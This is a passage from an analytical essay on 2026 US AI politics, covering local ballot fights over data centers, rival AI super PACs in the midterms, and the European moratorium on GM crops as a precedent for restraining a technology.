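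The 40 victories also exaggerate how one-sided opinion is, because measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Surveys, which avoid this problem, also found strong opposition. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more. In the exit poll, 56 per cent of voters also considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

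Organisers have found it much harder to win statewide. Campaigners for an Ohio constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,000 signatures by 1 July. They had about 60,000 in June, according to *Ohio residents continue signature collection for petition ban on data centers* (The Marietta Times, 2026), and now hope to reach the 2027 ballot. A few hundred neighbours can force a vote in a small city, but a state campaign needs money and professional staff.

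New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium, through a one-year order from Governor Kathy Hochul. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for a moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her Republican opponent, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt permits. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

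### The case for the projects

Supporters of data centers argue first that struggling towns need the money. In Independence, Missouri, officials said that a project by the company Nebius would help pay for schools and infrastructure in a financially troubled area. The developer Thor says its proposed data center in Urbana, Ohio, would bring the city $3 million a year in tax revenue (WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026)). That is a large sum for a city of about 11,000 people. Without the data center, the council would have to find the money elsewhere if it wanted better roads or more police.

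Such figures need checking, because they usually come from the developer and a tax abatement can cancel much of the benefit. Data centers also employ many people during construction but relatively few afterwards. Still, a resident may reasonably prefer lower taxes to an unspoiled view, and public meetings full of angry opponents may not represent such people well.

Developers also defend their secrecy. WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026) reports the argument that if a company announces its plans a year early, a competitor may buy land and build first. That is a good reason for secrecy while buying land, but a poor one for hiding the company's identity from residents after the city has approved the project, as happened in Piqua.

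Their complaint about changing rules is stronger. Thor says it had spent more than $19 million in Urbana, where the council changed the zoning code and paused construction after Thor had submitted its plans. If a city can reverse its rules at that stage, even companies that residents would welcome will hesitate to invest there. People who use AI also need data centers to be built somewhere. If every community refuses them, companies will look for places with weaker rules or poorer residents, who may be less able to object.

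In the Harwood dispute, Applied Digital's Nick Phillips told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*) that the company holds far more town halls and private meetings than the law requires. But Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the ballot measure, said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction started. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements two months before that.

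Companies have responded to opposition with money. Meta announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host its data centers, but earlier investments in two of them, Lebanon and Jeffersonville in Indiana, had not slowed fierce opposition (Gerber, 2026, *Lebanon, Jeffersonville expected to receive part of $1B Meta campaign*). Voters in Independence have removed three council members who supported tax breaks for the Nebius project, although construction continues. A Facebook group against that project has more than 100,000 members, about as many as the city has residents, so some members presumably live elsewhere. In late November, residents of Union, Ohio, were also discussing a recall over a data center in which their leaders saw no downsides.

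### Populists of the left and right

Gage observes that the AI Populists and the MAGA Populists both oppose the Tech Right on data centers. The left-wing populists include Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". Another is Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, who called the data center revolt the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

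The right-wing populists have a harder time because their party's president supports the industry. Leicht's explanation in *AI & Jobs* is that Republicans depend on an alliance between technology investors and Trump's base, and turning against AI would break it. The clearest example is the conflict between Steve Bannon and David Sacks. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, hosts a nationalist podcast and has long treated Silicon Valley as an oligarchy. He also objects to transhumanism, the belief system that much of the AI safety camp came from. Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wanted light national rules so that American companies could stay ahead of China.

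The first big fight was over preemption, which means using federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Bannon, child safety groups, musicians, and state officials from both parties campaigned against the provision. Musicians had a particular interest because a Tennessee law protects them from AI imitations of their voices.

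Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, tried to split these opponents. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists. Critics pointed out that the exemptions would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

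The margin was misleading, because the ban had clearly lost by the time of the vote and even Cruz voted to remove it. But the failed compromise is good evidence that the coalition was real, because its members refused an offer designed to satisfy some of them at the others' expense. Sacks's side later got part of what it wanted from the president. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says that Trump's order of December 2025 "neutered" state regulation by telling the federal government to sue states and withhold funds from them. "Neutered" is too strong, since an executive order can't repeal a state's laws, but a poor state might well give in to the pressure.

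Humans First tries to organise the right-wing side. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was a prominent figure in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the group describes itself as a grassroots conservative organisation, but that conservative outlets have disowned it and critics accuse it of being astroturf, a fake grassroots group, aligned with the left. People with anti-Trump signs had come to its data center protests in July. Its spokesperson, Chris Barron, responded that Trump's movement had grown by converting people. Protests against an unpopular building can be expected to draw politically mixed crowds, and Humans First also has Alex McCoy working on a left-wing coalition. Showing that the group is fake would require evidence about who funds it. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody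 in the group has any influence in the White House, which suggests that right-wing populists are still far from changing their own party's policy.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The data center campaigns brought left and right together without mentioning superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to unite them on that issue. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing such AI until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

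The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and an adviser to the Vatican. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

The institute made this possible by writing a very short text. Its 2023 pause letter contained many separate recommendations, and two of the footnotes offended people who might otherwise have agreed with it. The Statement contained one demand, and its preamble listed lost jobs, lost freedoms, threats to national security and extinction, so that signatories could choose their own reason. In Snow and Benford's terms, they shared a remedy without sharing a diagnosis. This is an efficient way to collect signatures, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the prohibition or decide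 which systems it covers, and Bannon and Rice might have great difficulty agreeing on either.

### Linking the grievances

One way to build such coalitions is what sociologists call frame bridging. Snow and three colleagues defined it in 1986 as linking frames that are ideologically compatible but organisationally unconnected. The people involved already have grievances, and an organiser supplies an account that connects these grievances.

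AI populists argue that job losses, harm to children and higher power bills are all symptoms of unaccountable control. In their view, a few companies decide what to build, and other people live with the consequences and have no chance to refuse. Parents never agreed to have a chatbot befriend their lonely child, nor clerks to train their replacements, nor homeowners to pay for a new power line. Populists say the officials who should protect these people have taken the companies' donations or signed their nondisclosure agreements. If they are right, fixing each problem separately will fail, because the same companies will cause the next one.

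Move to Amend's *Statement Supporting Area Residents Concerned about Proposed Data Centers* connected the projects in Piqua and nearby Sidney to corporate power in general. The group, which campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, noted that Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Meta and Alphabet had spent nearly $58 million lobbying Congress in 2025. It also warned that a data center might claim a constitutional right to refuse surprise environmental inspections. The statement offered residents worried about local issues such as water a broader political argument, though nothing suggests that many adopted it.

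Residents' reactions to money are a rough test of the theory. If people in Piqua had cared only about costs, Meta's offer should have made some difference, as should the money in Lebanon and Jeffersonville. The continued opposition fits the claim that people wanted a say, but it also has simpler explanations. The payments may have been too small or, in Piqua, too late, since the offer came nine months after a secret deal.

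The theory fits the other grievances less well. Regulators can make data centers pay for the power lines they need without changing who controls AI, and a law can set age limits for chatbots. A company that answered fully to its workers might still replace some of them. Voters may not share the populists' dislike of the companies either. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* discusses a report in which Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, argues that Democrats lost votes by attacking technology companies. The report cites November 2025 polling in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. Vorland's employer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the polling suggests that complaints about "unaccountable control" will persuade people more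 easily when they are about a particular secret agreement than when they are about an industry whose products people like.

A common objection is that a coalition with such broad aims won't protect anything in particular. Legislators have limited time, and companies will choose to meet the cheapest demands. If companies pay for their own electricity and add parental controls, many supporters will be satisfied and leave, and those who care about the remaining problems will lose their allies. This objection generalizes the worry that a mass movement would drop existential risk from its demands.

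Seismic, a nonprofit that studies how the public thinks about AI, questioned about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for its 2025 survey. Existential risk ranked last among their concerns, which suggests that people focused on it would lose out in a populist coalition. But a ranking gives little information about how strong each concern is. Someone can rank extinction below a child's safety and still support a treaty to prevent extinction. The survey also predates PauseAI's surge of sign-ups in the autumn of 2026.

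The objection is stronger against some coalitions than others. To block something, people only have to agree that they don't want it. The preemption ban threatened laws on children, artists and consumers, so stopping it protected all of those laws. The local ballots were also about something specific, however broad the campaigners' speeches were. Writing a new law is much harder, because someone has to decide what it will permit. New York's Democrats have already reached this stage. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, who previously wanted a three-year moratorium, is now touring the state to press Hochul to extend her one-year order and sign a broader bill.

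People who fear superintelligence are in the weakest position in this alliance. Fewer data centers would probably slow AI somewhat, but local bans cover data centers that store photographs as well as those that train the most advanced models, and a company can often build in the next county. Many residents would also accept a data center if it were quieter and farther from schools and the company paid for its electricity, but their allies in the AI safety camp would gain nothing from that compromise.

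## Rival money in the 2026 US elections

Opponents of data centers won their local votes with petitions and volunteers, but in the 2026 congressional elections the camps in the AI dispute competed mainly through super PACs. Many people on each side had first opposed each other two years earlier, over a California bill.

### The coalitions around SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths.

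The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with a youth group and a group that campaigns on economic inequality. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

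The opponents' best argument was about open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer can't recall such a model or control what others do with it, so a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse might have discouraged companies from releasing one. Supporters replied that the $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up. After Wiener narrowed the bill in August, Anthropic, which had not supported it before, decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He argued that a rule based on a model's size would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings and give the public a false sense of security.

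Much of each coalition outlasted the bill. In 2025 Wiener won a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, co-wrote a similar one, the RAISE Act. Both announced campaigns for the US House in the same week, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The network that Anthropic finances backed both. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI financed the network that tried to defeat Bores. The alliance between safety researchers and organised labour was looser, because by 2026 safety donors and unions were funding separate committees with different aims.

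### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate voted down the ban on state AI laws. It had about $100 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had called slowing AI a form of murder, was a founding donor. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want strict rules, and giving money to allies in both parties.

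Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. The timing fits Meyer and Staggenborg's theory of counter-movements better than e/acc's does. Supporters of state regulation won a visible victory, the losing side organised within weeks, and a rival group then formed to oppose its fund.

The populist committees were the last to form. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance. It was still "newly launched" in July 2026, when it had nearly $400,000 in the bank and Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Gage gives details of the donors, affiliates and results.

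| Network | Money and leaders | Affiliates | Message | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans, Building the Future | One light federal law should override the states | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
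| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans | Leading laboratories need binding rules, and both parties should support them | Its four main Democrats won; four of its five main Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, the teachers' union AFT, the professors' association AAUP | None | Money from the AI industry should be toxic to candidates | All five targets lost |
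| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | None | Democrats should stand up to the AI industry | All six targets lost |

A super PAC network can favor one AI policy while running ads about something else. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an ad called Chris Gober, a Republican supported by American Mission, a "MAGA warrior". The same donors funded both committees. Such ads can elect a friendly legislator without persuading any voters that light regulation is a good idea.

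### The money and the results

By 6 November, three days after the election, AI committees had spent $72.3 million on federal races. The Tech Right's committees spent $27.9 million, and those of the AI safety camp and the populists spent $44.4 million. Gage takes these figures from Transformer's tracker, which follows a hand-picked set of committees through their Federal Election Commission filings (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, had already counted $79 million by 3 November, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats. The totals probably differ because the two trackers use different criteria for which committees belong to the AI industry.

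Both counts predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December. The reports may reveal late donors, but they should change the totals only slightly because committees must disclose late spending on a race within 24 hours. Although the sums are large for a single issue, they are small for an American election. Donald Trump's super PAC alone spent $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

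The industry's side raised more money than its rivals but spent less on candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), and Stan says the network finished with just over $20 million. Spending on federal races explains only a small part of the difference. The rest presumably includes staff, general advertising, other campaigns and donations pledged but not yet paid.

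Nearly a third of all the money went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026) gives a total of $27 million, which may include spending by allied groups. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who used his victory speech to rebuke "the two big AI companies" for their interest in the seat. Public First therefore lost the race it spent the most on, which Gage's summary of its record omits because it covers only November. Leading the Future defeated Bores, an author of a state AI law, but the winner held similar views.

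The industry then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Some of its early primary victories had been just as safe. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that the race was never close, as Gober won more than half the vote and so avoided a run-off.

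The network backed Republicans in three competitive November races, and all three lost. It spent the most on Darline Graham, who was defending a Senate seat in South Carolina, with totals ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million depending on the source. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, who also lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the group's Kansas ad, which praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders would regulate it.

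The candidates' party explains these results much better than the source of their funding does. Apart from Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats, Gage and White name 17 candidates whom Public First, Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future supported. All five Democrats won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI dispute paid for their ads. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Public First had hoped to make AI safety a bipartisan cause, but few Republicans it supported will be in the new Congress.

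### Testing the populists' perfect record

Gage gives the populist committees' record as "11 for 11", meaning that every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. He counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both committees opposed him, so there were ten targets. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counted at least seven new Democratic Senate seats by the morning after the election, including one in Kansas.

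Suppose that each target already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, and that the ten results were independent of each other. The chance that all ten would lose without any help from the committees is then

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or 11 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance of losing, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Election results are not independent, because the same national mood affects them all, and this makes a clean sweep more likely. Imagine that before the election there was an even chance of a very good Democratic year, in which each target would lose with a probability of 95 per cent, and of an ordinary year, in which the probability was 65 per cent. Each target's overall chance of losing is still 80 per cent, but the chance of a sweep nearly triples:

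½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31.

In a very good year, the chance of a perfect record is 60 per cent. Such a record would be weak evidence of the committees' influence even if they did make a difference. If their ads raised each target's chance of losing from 90 to 95 per cent, which would be impressive for such small groups, a perfect record would become only 1.7 times as likely.

The populists have a better case in a few individual races. White listed three of the ten, in Arizona, Montana and Los Angeles, as too close to call on the morning after the election. Those candidates probably did not start with a 90 per cent chance of losing, and a modest sum can matter in a close race. If each of the three had an even chance of losing and each of the other seven targets had a 90 per cent chance, all ten would lose only 6 per cent of the time, assuming the results were independent. The Los Angeles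 target, Jimmy Gomez, was also a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat.

Husted's defeat is much harder to credit to them. Cryptocurrency committees spent more than $64 million to help him against Sherrod Brown, but Brown won. With so many other influences on the Ohio race, nobody could detect the effect of two small committees.

A group can also improve its record by choosing opponents who are already in trouble. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) criticises Fairshake for the reverse, backing candidates who were already likely to win. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The populists' record deserves the same scepticism, and a fairer test would compare their targets with candidates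 who had equally poor prospects in the summer but whom the committees did not target.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The headline of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reflects a common reading of this result, but voters could call several things a major factor, so the figure doesn't show that most of them put AI first. It also doesn't show that anyone changed sides, since a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers could truthfully have answered "major" and would have voted for the same candidate if nobody had mentioned AI.

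Campaigns may have prompted some of these answers. Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). People who have heard for months that data centers raise their bills are likely to mention data centers when a pollster asks. Their concern can still be sincere, but the campaigning makes it harder to tell whether the issue drew voters to the Democrats or Democratic voters picked it up from the campaigns.

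Other evidence has similar problems. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, but Climate Power, the group that published the poll, wants Democrats to campaign on the subject. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favourable to AI. That would be informative only if the Republicans who kept their seats had noticeably different records. Newsweek's scores also show that data centers were the only AI issue on which a legislator's party predicted their position, so a vote against a supporter of data centers was usually just a vote against a Republican.

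Transformer concluded after the election that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is probably true of the size of the Democratic victory, since Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living gave people ample reason to vote against Republicans. The conclusion is less certain for close races. Annie Andrews spent months calling her opponent in South Carolina "Data Center Darline" and won a seat few people had expected a Democrat to win. Comparing the swing in places with a disputed data center to the swing in similar places without one would give a better answer than asking voters for their reasons.

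Legislators may act on the 56 per cent figure whether or not it measures what decided the election. White observes that Fairshake's influence in Congress came partly from fear. A politician who believes that colleagues lost their seats over data centers has less reason to fear Leading the Future. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

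### When funded advocacy counts as a movement

All these networks claim to speak for people other than their donors. Sociologists have studied such claims most closely in campaigns that companies organise. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), Edward Walker examined the consultants whom companies pay to recruit citizens to write to legislators or attend hearings. The recruits were often real people who agreed with the cause, so a corporate sponsor did not by itself make a campaign fake. Walker used "astroturf" only for campaigns that paid their participants, invented support or concealed who was paying.

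Sympathetic outside donors pose a different problem, because they can influence which parts of a movement grow, as they did in the American civil rights movement. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundations mostly began funding it after Black protest was already under way, and that they favoured professional organisations over local protest groups.

These studies, together with the test of repeated, unpaid action outside official procedures, suggest asking of any funded group whether people take part without pay, whether they know who the sponsor is, and whether they could continue if the sponsor disagreed with them.

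Leading the Future is an interest group with several super PACs rather than a movement, because it asks the public only to watch its ads and vote. Its main donors appear in federal records, but it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary of Sledge's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

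The same standard excludes Public First, however sincerely Amodei fears what AI could do. Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $40 million, beginning with a $20 million gift reported in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. That money may have come from other donors, so the transfer doesn't prove that anyone broke the condition. Such conditions achieve little anyway, because money that pays for an organisation's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns.

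Unions have a better claim to speak for many people, since their members pay dues and elect their leaders. A union that strikes over the use of AI is taking part in a movement, but a teacher whose dues help pay for an ad against an Arizona congressman has not joined a campaign about AI. Teachers' unions also have an interest in protecting jobs. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are therefore super PACs like their opponents, with smaller budgets.

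Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors as one group, "Big AI", which has given more than $180 million to committees and nonprofits. It compares them with the oil and drug industries. Grouping them is fair as a complaint about how few people supply the money, all of whom have a financial stake in the rules. But it hides that much of the money paid for opposing campaigns, most obviously in Manhattan.

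The groups around the committees can still be movements. PauseAI's volunteers would be one even if a rich donor paid for their placards, as long as they could refuse the donor's instructions. The AI safety camp has shown some of this independence. Anthropic was the largest funder of the camp's campaigns in an election, and two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Among the populist groups, Who Decides is the most likely to qualify as a movement. Gage lists it as a group that organises people but spends nothing on candidates. It would qualify if the people it organises stay active between elections and have a say in what they do.

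## Genetically modified crops, nuclear power and climate as precedents for restraint

Many people who want AI slowed or stopped look to history for evidence that it can happen. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cites the campaign against the slave trade. Other activists cite the movements against genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear power and fossil fuels. These comparisons influence whether activists march, lobby, boycott or break the law, so a misleading one could waste years of work.

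### A test for historical comparisons

A feature shared by GM crops and AI is useful for comparing them only if it helped to cause what happened to GM crops. Both technologies were new and profitable, and rich companies promoted both. But if supermarkets kept GM food out of Europe, whether any business could similarly keep AI from reaching customers matters much more than the fact that Monsanto and OpenAI both had money.

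How a case was chosen also matters, because campaigners looking for inspiration tend to pick victories. If six successful campaigns all had allies in government, such allies would seem essential until someone found sixty failed campaigns that had them too. A good test of an analogy therefore involves checking which features the cases share, which of those features caused the outcome, how the case was chosen, and what happened in similar cases where the campaign failed.

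Legislators need such a test as much as activists do. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) describe an "analogy trap" in which governments treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and then apply rules that fit only part of it.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, published two studies in 2023 on whether protest can restrain a technology. In the longer one, Harrison examined whether protests could push the United States to pause AI unilaterally within about five years. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. The case appealed to Harrison partly because neither GM crops nor AI had caused a disaster that proved their danger.

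Activists had questioned genetic engineering since the 1980s, but few Europeans paid attention. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people, and GM crops began arriving in Europe at about the same time. In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with GM crops, but newspapers began to cover GM food more often and with more hostility. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

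The protests were small. Harrison found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. One group occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, and another stripped at the World Food Summit. Other activists destroyed trial crops, often in secret, to make experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer sell.

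Retailers gave these small groups much of their power. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its main competitors had followed by the spring of 1999. Coss, writing at the time, named large food retailers in Britain, France, Ireland and Belgium that were responding to customers' misgivings. Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, attributes their responsiveness to the structure of the industry. A few big chains dominated European food retailing, so a boycott could hurt any of them, while farms, seed suppliers and grain handlers were smaller and more numerous, which made it easy to keep GM and ordinary supplies apart. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, also considers industry structure a primary reason for the movement's success. Supermarkets lost little by giving in, because GM ingredients offered shoppers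 almost nothing they would miss.

Governments then turned public hostility into policy. Tiberghien and Papic (2006), in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, write that Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned a GM maize soon after the European Union approved it. Scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but member states' ministers would not overturn them. By 1998 the EU had approved 16 GM products, and 11 more applications were waiting. In June 1999 environment ministers, led by France, Greece and a few others, decided to hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. All member states except Britain, Spain, Portugal and Ireland signed one of two declarations to that effect, according to edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*. The French and German environment ministers were both members of Green parties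 at the time.

Harrison dates this unofficial moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but a World Trade Organization panel (WTO 2006) found that it lasted at least until August 2003. Approvals resumed in 2004 under some of the world's strictest labelling rules. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

### What caused the moratorium

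Food scares probably mattered less than the sequence of events suggests. Stephan cites surveys from before the scares in which a large majority of Europeans considered farm biotechnology harmful, and 85 per cent of those wanted stricter rules. He therefore calls BSE a catalyst rather than a trigger. It damaged trust in regulators and gave campaigners an opening, but many people already thought GM food was morally wrong, and Europeans in focus groups seldom used the word "risk".

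The American campaign against GM food is a useful comparison because it failed against the same crops and many of the same companies. In 2000, investigators found taco shells containing a GM corn approved only for animals. Public concern peaked over the next two years, as a coalition of groups campaigned on the issue, and then faded. In surveys that asked an open question about food labels, only 1 or 2 per cent of Americans mentioned GM ingredients. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, an estimated 75 per cent of processed food in the United States contained them, and most people did not realise they were so widespread. American food companies were harder to pressure, individual states had little say over federal regulators, and Americans trusted those regulators more.

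The European campaign against GM crops therefore depended on more than a small protest and a food scandal. Europe also had vulnerable retailers, sympathetic ministers and a decision-making system that let a minority of countries block approvals. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the campaigners' success to "peculiar circumstances" and describes it as rare in EU policymaking. The activists still mattered, because the retailers would have had little reason to act if nobody had threatened to embarrass them. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, credit a small group with closing markets to GM products, after which some of the largest companies cut their investment or sold their agricultural divisions.

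The victory was also limited, since Europe kept importing GM animal feed and farmers in 29 countries were growing GM crops by 2010. Europeans who did not want to eat GM food could still count the moratorium as a success, but an equivalent result for AI could not satisfy someone who thinks that one superhuman AI could kill everyone. In June 2026, European legislators also relaxed some of the rules, easing access to some plants that breeders make with newer gene-editing methods (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants equivalent to conventionally bred ones get a simpler approval process, while the remaining gene-edited plants stay under the older GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

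### Harrison's premises in 2026

Harrison concluded that a pause was possible but would be difficult, mainly because it lacked political allies. One reason for optimism was that AI companies seemed to be lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year, but European activists still beat the industry.

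That reason no longer holds. Leading the Future's network alone raised about as much in eight months as those companies had spent in six years. Five large technology companies spent more than twice the biotechnology industry's yearly figure on lobbying Congress in 2025, though not all of that lobbying concerned AI. The AI industry's opponents also have more money than opponents of GM crops did. Committees from the AI safety and populist camps outspent the Tech Right on federal races in 2026, which has no parallel in the GM campaign. But much of the safety camp's money comes from Anthropic, an AI developer that does not want to stop building AI.

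Harrison's worry about allies, which came from finding no governing party that supported a pause in 2023, also needs revising. Since then, prominent people on the American left and right have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, British parliamentarians have signed a statement about extinction, and New York's governor has halted new data centers for a year. There are now more allies, but most of those with power to block something can block only construction, whereas the Green ministers of 1999 could vote directly on the products they opposed.

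Local campaigns against data centers resemble the GM movement more closely than PauseAI does, because they have many separate officials to persuade and a victory in one place can encourage campaigns elsewhere. Harrison doubted that American states would push one another towards stricter AI rules, because a company could move from California to Texas. Relocation is still a problem, although Texas may now restrict data centers itself.

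AI also has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets, because companies sell chatbots directly to users or give them away. Harrison expected boycotts to fail because developers were not chasing quick profits, though Anthropic's share sale might change this a little. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest weakened biotechnology's supporters inside firms, divided their leaders and made investment seem less certain. Some firms then moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Similar divisions are plausible in AI companies, which already employ people who share the protesters' fears, but protesters would gain little if a company moved its research abroad.

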